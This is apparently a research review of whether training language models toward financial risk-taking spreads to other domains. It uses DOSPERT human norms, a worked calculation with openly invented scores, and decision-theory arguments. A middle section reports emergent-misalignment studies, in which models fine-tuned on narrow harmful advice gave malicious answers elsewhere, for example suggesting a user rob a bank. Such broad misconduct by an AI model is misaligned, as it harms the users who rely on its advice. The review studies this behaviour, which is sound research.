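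None of them tested the opening example, in which a model trained on money gambles advises someone about surgery or a mountain route. The closest good they tested was lives saved, but a menu with exact odds of saving people is very different from a patient's question about a knee operation. The model's answer to the patient would also depend on how dangerous it thinks the operation is. Only Wang and colleagues asked about perceived danger, and the only decisions they measured were between money lotteries.

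The studies also don't show whether training lowers risk-taking by the same amount in every domain or erases the differences between domains. Running the tests from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* before and after training on money gambles would distinguish the two.

Finally, the results are hard to compare with human data. DOSPERT has human norms, but Wang and colleagues chart their DOSPERT results without giving numerical values. The other two studies report numbers, but no group of people has answered their questions, so there is no human standard deviation for judging whether a 20-point rise in caution about lives is large.

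## Spread between risk-taking and ethical conduct

A developer who makes a model bolder about money might also make it less honest. DOSPERT gives some reason for concern, because it includes ethics as one of five risk domains, with items about affairs, questionable tax deductions and keeping a wallet that contains $200. These are risks because the person might get caught, but most of them also involve wronging someone, so a high score in this domain can reflect boldness, weak scruples or both.

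### Ethical scores and cheating in people

People who report taking more ethical risks also tend to report taking more risks of other kinds, especially health and safety risks, which the DOSPERT scale does not cleanly separate from ethical ones.

*Decision-making competence predicts domain-specific risk attitudes* (Weller, Ceschi and Randolph, 2015) cites evidence that ethical scores also predict actual cheating. In one experiment, 376 Israeli students guessed the results of 20 coin tosses at home and reported how many they got right. Students who could earn money for correct guesses reported 11.2 on average, compared with 10.4 for students whose reports didn't affect their pay. Ethical scores correlated with reported successes at about 0.25 in the first group, but not significantly in the second. The real link with cheating is probably stronger than 0.25, because luck strongly affects the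 number of correct guesses in 20 tosses and the students' answers to the six ethical items weren't very consistent with each other (alpha = 0.55).

Students tossed the coin at home, where nobody could catch them lying, so lying involved almost no risk. The ethical score therefore seems to measure a willingness to do wrong, not just boldness. In the group that could profit from lying, the financial score had a weaker correlation with reported successes (0.12, not significant) than the ethical score did (0.25). With about 190 students, however, this difference could be due to chance.

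Two other experiments did find a link between general risk-taking and dishonesty. In *Is Risk Taking Propensity Associated with Unethical Behaviors*, people who took more risks in a behavioural task also cheated more for their own benefit. They thought they were less likely to get caught, which may explain the cheating.

These are correlations, so they don't show that making someone bolder would make them less honest. Gino and Margolis (2011) came closer to testing this by leading some people to focus on achieving gains and others on avoiding losses. The first group reported more risk-taking on ethical matters and then behaved less ethically. But the manipulation changed a general outlook, so it can't show what a change in attitude to financial risk alone would do.

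### Training for good conduct

There is some evidence that training in ethics affects risk-taking in language models. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk preferences of 50 models. Those that ranked as safer on a public leaderboard tended to be more cautious about money, with a correlation of about 0.3.

They then fine-tuned five of the models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies, such as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, which had the most room for ethical improvement.

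| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars bet on a gamble, out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six options, from safest (1) to riskiest (6) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in a share index fund instead of bonds (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The gamble in the second row has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a 67% chance of losing it, for an average gain of 15.5 cents per dollar bet. No one is harmed if the model loses, so avoiding harm is no reason for it to bet less.

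Across the five models, a 10% rise in ethics scores was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk appetite. This estimate depends heavily on Mistral, whose harmlessness score rose from 56% to 100%. GPT-4o started above 90% on all three qualities and changed little. Ouyang and colleagues repeated each task 500 times per model, but that doesn't make up for having only five models.

Mistral may also have become worse at following instructions. When told to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, the original model gave average investment scores of 7.23, 4.32 and 3.56. After training on all three qualities, the scores were 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61, so the instructions made little difference. Its score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%. A control model trained on ethically neutral conversations would help separate the effect of ethical content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

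The trained model also predicted less growth in companies' investment spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average forecast from earnings calls fell from 0.124 to 0.001. But "no change" and an answer that the text contains no information both score zero, so the model may just have declined more often to make a forecast.

A possible human parallel is an experiment by Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2017), cited by Ouyang and colleagues, in which reminding bankers of their profession reduced their demand for risky assets. Even if ethical training makes models more cautious, training them to be bolder would not necessarily make them less ethical.

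### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with three sets of advice, one on risky investments, one on extreme sports and one containing bad medical advice.

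Researchers usually have another model grade the answers, and count an answer as misaligned only if it is both harmful and coherent. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) created their own harmful training data for the same three subjects. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training.

| Model | Medical training | Sports training | Finance training |
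|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 48.1 | 47.8 | 53.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.1 | 45.5 | 47.9 |

The test covered medicine, sports and finance, so each model faced some questions on the subject it had been trained on, and the rates don't measure misconduct on unrelated questions alone. Financial training had only a slightly stronger effect than the other two. Askin and colleagues also found that misconduct depended more on the task than on the subject. For example, a model trained to give harmful advice was more likely to misbehave when giving advice on another subject than when summarizing a text.

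Mixing ordinary data into the training can greatly weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on each of Turner and colleagues' three datasets, together with ordinary chat data. Of the six resulting models, only Qwen3-8B trained on the financial data was clearly affected, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points) on ten questions from Betley and colleagues. The paper attributes the low rates to the chat data. The gap between this 18% and Askin and colleagues' figure of about 50% doesn't measure how much the chat data helped, because the two studies used different questions.

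Later training on ordinary data can also reverse the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. The side effects of training a model on risky choices might therefore depend heavily on what else the training includes.

### Does boldness or harmfulness spread?

The advice in the financial and sports datasets is harmful as well as bold. An adviser who tells a user to put their emergency savings into a speculative stock wrongs that user, whereas someone who knows the odds and can afford to lose wrongs nobody by taking a favourable gamble. The results could therefore mean that a model that learns to take risks with money or on mountains also takes ethical risks, or that it has learned to give people answers that hurt them.

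Training a language model on bad advice can cause broad misconduct even when the advice has little to do with taking risks. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including mathematics, education and car maintenance. All eight led to a similar degree of misalignment, while training on correct answers in the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

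Later studies found the same pattern in other models and subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), wrong advice about cars, careers or education made OLMo 3 7B give misaligned answers more than 40% of the time, although over 95% of the original model's answers were aligned. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned training on trivia raised harmfulness more than misaligned training on code, with average scores of 0.71 and 0.39.

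Some of the bad medical advice is too cautious. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) quote an answer telling a user that a new exercise routine and dietary supplements disqualify them from giving blood, and that they should avoid both for at least six months. If boldness were the main cause of misalignment, examples like this should weaken the effect of the medical data. But in their OLMo model, the internal changes associated with misalignment were very similar after medical and financial training (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction).

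#### Removing questions about risk

Another way to separate the explanations is to test models on questions where boldness shouldn't matter. The usual tests include questions about making money quickly and about dangerous activities, so a model that had merely become reckless could give answers that count as misaligned.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed every question close to finance, physical risk, medical safety, illegality or acutely vulnerable users. This left 35 of 64 questions, on topics such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave misaligned answers to 28.6% of them after seeing examples of risky financial advice, and to 31.4% after examples of extreme-sports advice. When the researchers presented the same advice as documents to consult, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4%.

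This is good evidence that the spread went beyond recklessness about money or physical danger. But Liu and colleagues put eight examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, and several other leading models showed no difference between examples and documents. Fine-tuning may spread misconduct differently. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on questions that the original model represented internally as closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and misconduct averaged −0.73, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, which are easier to predict than individual answers. Models that saw examples of evil answers in the prompt did not show this pattern.

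#### Problems for the harmfulness explanation

Harmful training data doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment either. Li and colleagues cite Woodruff (2025), who found that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences also caused it. One example expresses a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is neither bold nor harmful. Liu and colleagues found that misalignment was 16.4 points higher after training on examples of false beliefs than after training on documents containing the same beliefs, about half the effect of the risky advice. The model may be learning something broader, such as not to behave like a normal, helpful assistant.

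Wang and colleagues argue that the spread occurs because training activates a harmful character the model already knows how to imitate. They identified an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues object that a complete switch to an evil character should affect all questions, but the effect appears mainly on those close to the training data. Both could be right if the fine-tuned model adopts the character more strongly on some questions than on others.

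Harmfulness still explains most of these results better than boldness does. Boldness isn't necessary for emergent misalignment, since training on wrong answers about mathematics can cause it. But the evidence doesn't show whether boldness alone would be enough.

### Training on sensible risks

Testing whether boldness alone is enough requires training on risky choices that are sensible and harm nobody. A good experiment would train four copies of the same model, one on each kind of advice in this table.

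| | Good for the user | Bad for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Take a favourable gamble you understand and can afford to lose | Put your emergency savings into a speculative stock |
| Cautious | Insure your house against a fire you couldn't afford | Refuse a safe operation that you badly need |

If boldness causes misconduct, both copies trained on bold advice should misbehave on unrelated questions. If harmfulness causes it, both copies trained on harmful advice should. The researchers would also need to check that training on bold, harmless advice had worked, by testing whether the model took favourable gambles more often than before.

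In the closest existing experiment, by Wang, Li and Chen, risk-seeking lottery training affected ethical self-ratings less than financial ones. But the training targeted a willingness to accept unfavourable gambles as well as favourable ones, and the study didn't test ethical conduct.

All four datasets should use the same format, because Li and colleagues found that changing the format of the training data while keeping its content cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Otherwise, if training on lottery menus caused no misconduct, the reason could be the menu format rather than the harmlessness of the gambles.

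The user's consent to risk also needs careful handling. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) includes a training pair in which a user with a small emergency fund asks what to do with it. The second version adds that the user will take significant risks for higher returns, and the training teaches the model to answer both versions the same way. That may be wise for an emergency fund, but a model that did this for every user would ignore a wealthy investor's informed choice. The sensible-risk examples should therefore state what the user wants and can afford to lose.

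The tests should include a chance to lie for gain without being caught, like the students' coin tosses. If a model became bolder about surgery but remained honest in such a test, its risk attitude would have spread to another domain without making it more willing to deceive.

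## Calculating whether a model's transfer exceeds the human pattern

Suppose a developer trains a model to take bold money gambles and wants to know whether the boldness has spread to other domains more than it would in people. The developer can calculate this directly with DOSPERT, because researchers have published human standard deviations and correlations for all five of its domains. The example below uses invented model scores and real human figures.

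### The model's shifts and transfer ratios

The first step is to give the model the whole DOSPERT questionnaire before and after training, with identical prompts, and convert each change in score into human standard deviations. The financial shift should come from the questionnaire's financial items, even though the training used lotteries, because the human correlations are between sets of questionnaire items.

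The second step is to divide the shift in each untrained domain by the shift in finance, which gives the transfer ratio. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and a ratio of 1 means the domain moved as far as finance did, relative to the differences between people. The averages over ten training runs in the table are invented, but the standard deviations come from Blais and Weber's 2006 study.

| Domain | Before | After | Change | Human standard deviation | Shift in standard deviations | Transfer ratio |
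|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial (trained) | 16.0 | 31.4 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 2.00 | |
| Recreational | 21.0 | 31.9 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Health/safety | 14.5 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Ethical | 8.2 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Social | 30.1 | 33.3 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The standard deviations depend on which human sample the developer uses. For health and safety, the standard deviation is about 7.1 points among the young adults in *Stability of Risk Perception Across Pandemic and Non-pandemic Situations Among Young Adults* and about 8.5 among the 382 adults Blais and Weber recruited online for their 2009 report. One health item differed between the two samples. The model's health shift would be 0.81 standard deviations using the first sample and 0.69 using the second, so a developer should choose one sample in advance and use it for every domain.

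The ratio is also unreliable if the financial shift is small, because dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies the error. If the financial score reaches the top of its scale, the test understates the financial shift and the ratio comes out too high. Tests based on choices have a similar limit. Reeck and colleagues could not calculate how much extra expected value 41 of their 304 participants needed before accepting a gamble, because those people's choices never crossed the point of indifference. Some took the sure payment every time. The same calculation would fail for a model that takes every gamble after training.

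### The predicted human value

The third step is to predict how bold a comparable person would be. If two domains correlate at r, people who are two standard deviations bolder than average in one are, on average, 2r standard deviations bolder in the other. *Assessing a domain-specific risk-taking construct* (Shou and Olney, 2020) combined the correlations from 28 publications and estimated 0.32 for finance and recreation. The trained model is two standard deviations bolder about finance than its earlier self, and people that far above the human average in finance would be, on average, about 0.64 standard deviations bolder than average about recreation. Dividing 0.64 by 2 gives 0.32, so the correlation itself is the human counterpart of the transfer ratio.

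That figure is too low for a fair comparison. Random error in people's answers weakens the correlation, while averaging over many answers removes most of the random error from the model's scores. The fourth step corrects for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. A correlation of 0.35 between two scales with reliabilities of 0.8 becomes 0.35/0.8, or about 0.44. Shou and Olney's average reliabilities (alphas) are 0.78 for finance and 0.80 for recreation, so the correlation of 0.32 becomes 0.32/√(0.78 × 0.80), or about 0.41.

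The table gives the same calculation for each domain. The factor-score column provides a check, using data from the 3,123 American adults in the 2022 study by Frey and colleagues. A factor score estimates what a person's answers within a domain have in common, so it contains less random error than a simple total.

| Domain compared with finance | Average correlation (95% interval) | Reliability | Corrected correlation | Factor-score correlation | Model's transfer ratio |
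|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational | 0.32 (0.30 to 0.35) | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Health/safety | 0.30 (0.27 to 0.34) | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Ethical | 0.34 (0.30 to 0.37) | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Social | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.21) | 0.68 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.28 |

A corrected correlation describes scores without measurement error, which have smaller standard deviations across people than the published ones. Dividing by the reliability of the finance scores alone would account for this, but would change none of the four figures by more than 0.02.

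Only the model's transfer to recreation is well above both human figures. Transfer to health is at or below them, and transfer to ethics is far below. Whether transfer to social risks exceeds the human pattern depends on which figure the developer uses. The two figures probably differ partly because Frey and colleagues' financial factor mostly reflects DOSPERT's three gambling items, which have loadings of 0.84 to 0.87, compared with 0.24 to 0.44 for the three investing items. In Blais and Weber's 2009 sample, social risk-taking correlated at 0.14 with gambling and 0.31 with investing, while health risk-taking correlated at 0.52 with gambling and 0.36 with investing. The gambling figures are probably the better baseline for a developer who trains on lotteries, and the investing figures for one who trains an investment assistant.

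Even for recreation, the human figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because the interval is for the average across studies, not the range of their results. The average also mixes ratings of likelihood with ratings of perceived risk and benefit. For likelihood ratings alone, the corrected correlation in Blais and Weber's sample is 0.51 for gambling and 0.56 for investing. In Rosman and colleagues' American panel, it is 0.58 for finance as a whole, barely below the model's ratio of 0.60.

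The correction can also be badly wrong when a scale is unreliable. Rosman and colleagues' medical items have a low alpha, so the correction raises their correlation with finance from 0.33 to 0.58 and multiplies any error in the 0.33 by the same factor. A developer worried about surgery would do better to report both figures than to rely on the higher one.

A model with a ratio above the human figure can still resemble some people. With a correlation of 0.41, about a third of people who are two standard deviations bolder about finance would be at least 1.2 standard deviations bolder about recreation, as this model is.

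### Uncertainty from training runs and items

The fifth step is to work out how much the ratio could vary by chance. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, for example because the examples came in a different order. If the recreational ratio has a standard deviation of 0.12 across the ten runs, the standard error of the average is 0.12/√10, or about 0.04.

The choice of activities matters more. Suppose the recreational items rose by these amounts:

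| Camping | Skiing | Rafting | Skydiving | Bungee jumping | Flying a small plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

To see how much the result depends on these six activities, the developer draws six of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. A draw with camping twice, flying twice, rafting once and skydiving once lowers the rise from 10.9 points to 7.4 and the ratio from 0.60 to 0.41. The developer repeats this thousands of times, redrawing the financial items as well. Suppose the three kinds of betting and the speculative stock rose by 3.0 to 3.2 points, the business venture by 1.8 and the diversified fund by 1.2. The standard error from the choice of items is then about 0.13.

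Together, the two sources of error give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9 for the recreational ratio. All the human figures for recreation fall inside it, so this developer can't conclude that the model's transfer exceeds the human pattern. More training runs would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only six items per domain. Using 24 similar items per domain would halve that part of the error, but people would have to answer the new items too.

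### Controls

A precise ratio could still reflect something other than a change in risk attitude. The developer should check at least five alternatives.

#### Changed estimates of danger

The model may rate itself more likely to go skydiving because it now considers skydiving safer. To check this, the developer also collects ratings of perceived risk and expected benefit. Suppose perceived risk falls by an average of 1.2 points for the six recreational activities, while expected benefit stays the same. In Frey and colleagues' regression, each additional point of perceived risk lowers the likelihood rating by 0.55, so the fall would account for about 0.66 points per item, or 4.0 of the 10.9 points across the six items.

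This is only a rough estimate, since the link may differ between domains. Rosman and colleagues found that the likelihood of taking a risk and perceived risk correlated at −0.49 for ethics and −0.28 for recreation, but not significantly for finance. A more direct test is to state the chance of injury in the question. If the model's rise disappears, it came from a change in the model's estimate of the danger. The developer shouldn't subtract the 4.0 points and compare the remainder with 0.41, because the human correlation also includes people who are bold because they see less danger.

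#### A drift towards higher ratings

Training could raise a model's ratings on every question, which would look like transfer to every domain. Ratings of cautious activities would then rise too, and the developer can remove this drift with the half-difference method described earlier before recalculating the ratios.

The human figures may contain a similar bias. Shou and Olney point out that wording all the items in one direction may have contributed to the correlations between domains. If so, a developer who corrects only the model's scores will compare them with a human figure that is too high, and could miss transfer that exceeds the human pattern.

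#### Refusals

New refusals can raise a domain's average even when no rating changes, so the developer should first compare only the items that the model answered both times. Filling in each missing answer with a 1 and then with a 7 shows how much the refusals could affect the result. For recreation, one missing answer can change the total by up to 6 points, or 0.66 human standard deviations.

Some failures to answer are less obvious than a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes split a question into several scenarios and gave a recommendation for each, or got stuck in their reasoning and never gave a final answer. The developer should count these cases separately before and after training.

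#### Lost competence

Fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to follow the questions, and careless answers can look like risk-seeking. According to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis of studies in people, most risk-taking tasks often misclassify random choices as risk-seeking. If a cautious model that used to take 20% of gambles starts choosing at random, it will take about 50%.

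Random answers on DOSPERT average 4, which gives a domain total of 24, so they raise scores below 24 and lower scores above it. In the worked example, if the trained model answered 14% of items at random and the rest as before, its ethical score would rise by 2.2 points, which equals the observed change. But its recreational score would rise by only 0.4 points, and its social score would fall by about 0.9. The observed social score rose, so random answers could explain the small ethical shift but not the general pattern.

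Questions with a clearly correct answer provide a further check. For example, no attitude to risk justifies choosing a 50% chance of $40 over a sure $50. The developer can also use a check from Rosman and colleagues, who excluded 11 people for rating giving blood as riskier than donating a kidney.

#### Questions unrelated to risk

Lottery training might also teach a model to prefer whichever option sounds more exciting, or to choose the second of two options. The developer can test for this with choices that involve no real risk, such as choosing between a lively restaurant and a quiet one. If these choices change as much as the recreational ones, the model has probably learned something broader than a risk attitude.

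To help measure such side effects, the developer can train a placebo copy of the model on the same lotteries, with the "correct" answers assigned at random. Suppose this copy's scores rise by 1.1 points for finance and 1.9 for recreation. Subtracting these increases from the real model's changes leaves shifts of 1.86 and 0.99 standard deviations, so the transfer ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.53.

### Training many models instead of one

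The calculation's main weakness is that it compares a change within one model to a correlation between people. Because the correlation of 0.41 partly reflects shared influences such as upbringing, a model with a ratio of 0.41 could still show more transfer than a person would.

A better design would give the questionnaire to many models from different developers, then train several copies of each towards different financial attitudes, from very cautious to very bold. The correlation between the untrained models' financial and recreational scores would be closely comparable to the human correlation, since models, like people, differ for many reasons. After training, the researcher could compare copies of the same model and measure how many standard deviations the recreational score moves for each standard deviation of movement in the financial score. If the correlation among untrained models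 were 0.4 and the recreational score moved by 0.8, training would have linked the two domains more tightly than the existing differences between models suggest.

For copies of a single model, the size of the movement is more informative than the correlation. Suppose five copies have these invented shifts, in human standard deviations:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
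| Finance | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Recreation | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The correlation is 1, although only a tenth of the financial shift transferred. A correlation equals the transfer ratio times the spread of the financial scores, divided by the spread of the recreational scores. Correlations across a set of trained models are therefore comparable with human correlations only if the models vary about as much as people do in both domains.

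Wang and colleagues have done much of the training for such a study. They used DPO to train each of six models towards six targets, and the 36 versions chose in line with their targets on 85% to 98% of new lotteries. But only one of the targets is risk-seeking throughout, and the researchers gave DOSPERT to only a few of the versions. Testing all 36 would also leave a lot of uncertainty. The versions are not independent, because they are copies of six models, but even with 36 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.41 would have a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.65. With 200 independent models, the interval would be about 0.29 to 0.52.

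The analysis should use each model's measured financial attitude rather than its target, because training can miss the target slightly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a nearly risk-neutral version of Llama 3.1 8B had a target coefficient of 0.0001 but a measured coefficient of 0.000087, a gap of about four standard errors.

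## Deciding whether wide transfer is coherent or excessive

Even if firmer figures showed that boldness about money had spread to recreation further in the model than it does in people, the difference would not necessarily be a fault in the model. Human correlations describe how people behave, which is a poor standard of correctness.

People break the usual rules of coherence even when only money is at stake. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for Rethink Priorities, describes a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais. The first is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain $1 million. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people choose the chance of $5 million.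 If nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility curve fits both.

Some differences in how people take risks across domains could be mistakes too. A household that overpays to insure its house and turns down a better deal on its car insurance may never have compared the two. A model that treated both policies alike would transfer more than the household does and would serve the household better.

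Transfer can also be a fault when it is weaker than in humans. If training on lotteries makes an assistant even slightly more likely to recommend surgery, some patients get worse advice for no good reason. Whether transfer is a fault must depend on whether there are good reasons to treat the two domains alike.

### Different caution from one set of values

Ana, an invented patient with a painful knee, puts these values on money and on time without pain:

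| Prize | Value to Ana |
|---|---|
| $2,500 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 100 |
| 5 months without pain | 50 |
| 10 months without pain | 100 |

She values money at the square root of the dollar amount, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Each month without pain adds the same 10 points. Zero dollars and zero pain-free months are both worth zero.

A coin flip for $10,000 or nothing has an average value of 50, so Ana would swap it for a sure $2,500, half the expected amount. A coin flip for ten months without pain or none also has an average value of 50, but she would swap it for a sure five months, the full expected amount. She looks very cautious about money and neutral about her knee, but both choices follow from the same table. Someone who only needed to get through the next two months at work might show the opposite pattern.

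Equal caution in both domains would therefore be wrong for Ana. An assistant that watched her choices about money might learn that she accepts a guaranteed payment of half a gamble's average payoff. If it applied that lesson to her knee, it would give up the coin flip for two and a half months of guaranteed relief, when she would want at least five.

The assistant's choices would still be coherent, because they fit someone for whom additional months lose value as fast as additional dollars do. Coherence is a weak requirement because almost any combination of attitudes to money and health fits some set of utilities. A model can meet it while serving preferences that nobody involved has. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* acknowledges a related limit. Someone who takes a small certain sum over a chance of a large one may dislike uncertainty or have no use for the larger sum, and the benchmark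 does not distinguish between these reasons.

### Risk attitudes with the prizes matched

Dillenberger and Lu separate these explanations by matching prizes that the chooser finds equally good when they are certain. For Ana, $10,000 matches ten months without pain, and receiving no money matches getting no relief. They then compare gambles that give the matched prizes the same probabilities. An agent is more "pure risk averse" in the domain where it likes these gambles less. Ana values both coin flips at 50, so her pure risk attitude is the same for money and for her knee. If she would accept as little as three certain pain-free months in place of the ten-month flip, the table would not explain that choice, and she would be more pure risk averse about her knee than about money.

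The main example is a traveller who finds a trip to Rome as good as $3,000, New York as good as $2,950 and Barcelona as good as $2,800. He is risk-neutral about money, so he values an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 at $2,900. Expected utility theory implies that he should also value an even chance of Rome or Barcelona at $2,900, and therefore prefer a certain trip to New York. But he prefers the gamble, because he tolerates more risk with cities than with money.

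To allow this, Dillenberger and Lu add a second curve, φ, for each domain. Within a domain, the value of a gamble is:

V = φ⁻¹(average of φ(u))

Here u is the ordinary utility of each prize, the average is weighted by the probabilities, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back to the ordinary scale. Suppose Barcelona has a utility of 0, New York 0.75 and Rome 1. For money φ(u) is just u, and for cities it is u⁴. For an even chance of Barcelona or Rome, the average of 0⁴ and 1⁴ is 0.5, and its fourth root is about 0.84, which is higher than New York's 0.75. This gamble is worth about $2,968. When a gamble mixes domains, the model averages the domains' separate values, weighted by probability.

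The researcher can infer the domains from a person's valuations instead of deciding them in advance. The same traveller finds the Rockies as good as $3,000 and the Alps as good as $2,800, and he values an even chance of either at $2,900, as he would an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 in cash. So for him, mountain holidays belong in the same domain as money, and city holidays are in a separate one.

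A researcher can detect this grouping by substituting one prize for another. Replacing Rome with $3,000 in the gamble against Barcelona lowers the gamble's value from $2,968 to $2,900, although the traveller finds Rome and $3,000 equally good. Replacing the Rockies with $3,000 in the gamble against the Alps leaves that gamble's value unchanged. The full test repeats such comparisons with other prizes and probabilities, using at most three prizes at a time. Dillenberger and Lu suggest using it to decide when an estimate of risk aversion from health insurance can predict someone's investments. The estimate carries over if the outcomes belong to one domain; otherwise, the analyst has to measure risk aversion again.

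The same method would work for a trained model. Suppose that after training, a model values a coin flip for $100 at $38, and that it treats $100 as equal to 50 GPU-hours and $38 as equal to 19. It should then value a coin flip for 50 GPU-hours at 19 hours. If it values the flip at 25 hours instead, it is less averse to risk with computing time than with money, and the gap can't be due to how it values the two goods. Running the comparison before and after training would show whether training had changed the model's attitude to risk or how it values the goods.

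#### The case for one attitude everywhere

Under expected utility theory, a pure risk attitude can't differ between domains. If Rome and $3,000 are equally good, swapping one for the other in a gamble doesn't change the gamble's value, so a gamble over two cities can be turned into an equally good gamble over money by swapping both prizes. Dillenberger and Lu point out that many rival theories share this requirement, including rank-dependent theories, which let a chooser give extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends one such theory. One can therefore reject expected utility theory and still hold that caution should be the same across domains when the prizes are equally good.

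Buchak's account of risk attitudes also favours uniformity across domains. She treats these attitudes as strategies for getting what one values. If the calculation already includes how much a person values each prize, it is hard to see why the strategy should change when the prize is something other than money.

A traveller who does change strategy can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose he holds a ticket that pays $3,000 on heads and $2,800 on tails. For a $50 fee, a dealer offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a trip to Rome on heads and Barcelona on tails. He accepts because he thinks the second ticket is worth $68 more. After the coin lands, the dealer offers to buy the trip for a dollar more than its cash equivalent, which is $3,000 for Rome and $2,800 for Barcelona, and he accepts again. Either way, he ends up with $49 less than his first ticket would have paid.

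The traveller could reply that he spent the $49 on suspense, as people do when they buy surprise trips. If he enjoys suspense, a surprise trip to Rome is a different prize from a trip to Rome that he booked, and expected utility theory can handle his choices after all. This defence is plausible for holidays, but much less plausible for a model that takes more risk with GPU-hours than with the dollars it could sell them for.

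There is also some evidence that people's willingness to take risks, as they perceive them, is more stable across situations than their choices are. *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997) found this pattern, and much of the apparent inconsistency in choices came from people seeing different amounts of danger. But the situations it compared differed mainly in whether people faced gains or losses, which is a smaller difference than that between investing and surgery. The first DOSPERT study, which did compare areas of life, found no reliable ranking of people on this attitude.

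### Predictability, context and the user

Developers disagree more about what they want a model to do than about logic. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* treats the value of consistency across domains as dependent on the model's purpose. If a model's attitude to risk is the same everywhere, a test with tokens predicts what it will do with a pension fund. If the attitude depends on context, the test predicts much less, but the model may respond better to each situation. In the paper's example, a hedge fund manager tests a model with a small sum, finds it risk-neutral, then hands over the full portfolio. If the model grows more cautious as the stakes rise, the fund could miss out on millions of dollars.

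The benchmark also shows that a model can be predictable and still overlook relevant factors. The leading models that maximized expected value ignored diminishing returns and gave almost no weight to legal limits. Such a model would value Ana's $10,000 coin flip at $5,000, twice what it is worth to her.

The conflict is sharpest when a developer can't tell which feature of the situation changed the model's choice. If a model becomes more cautious as the stated chance of injury rises, it is sensitive to context and still fairly predictable. It is harder to use if its caution depends on whether the prompt mentions a hospital, even if its average level of caution is sensible.

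Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which act as a person's representative and should copy that person's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose developers choose an attitude that gets good results. Proxy agents suit people who care about the risk itself, while tools suit people who care only about the results. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on an extreme gamble and wins. If the client cares only about the money, they have lost nothing, but if they also care about not having their savings put at risk, the adviser has wronged them.

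A proxy should carry risk attitudes across domains as much as its user does. For a tool, the developer can choose either a fixed risk profile or one that varies with the domain and the stakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant that is more cautious than a restaurant-booking assistant. Wide transfer would undo that design by making the two behave alike. They warn that language models tend to overgeneralize from instructions, so a user who asks for a cautious restaurant booking may get caution in matters they never mentioned.

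#### Is it safer to err towards caution?

When a user's attitude to risk is unknown, a model that spreads caution across domains may seem more forgivable than one that spreads boldness. Buchak argues for a similar default: when we choose for someone else, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, unless we know otherwise. In her example, a driver finds that the back seat belts in a shared car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing the belts, but not to repair them and arrive late.

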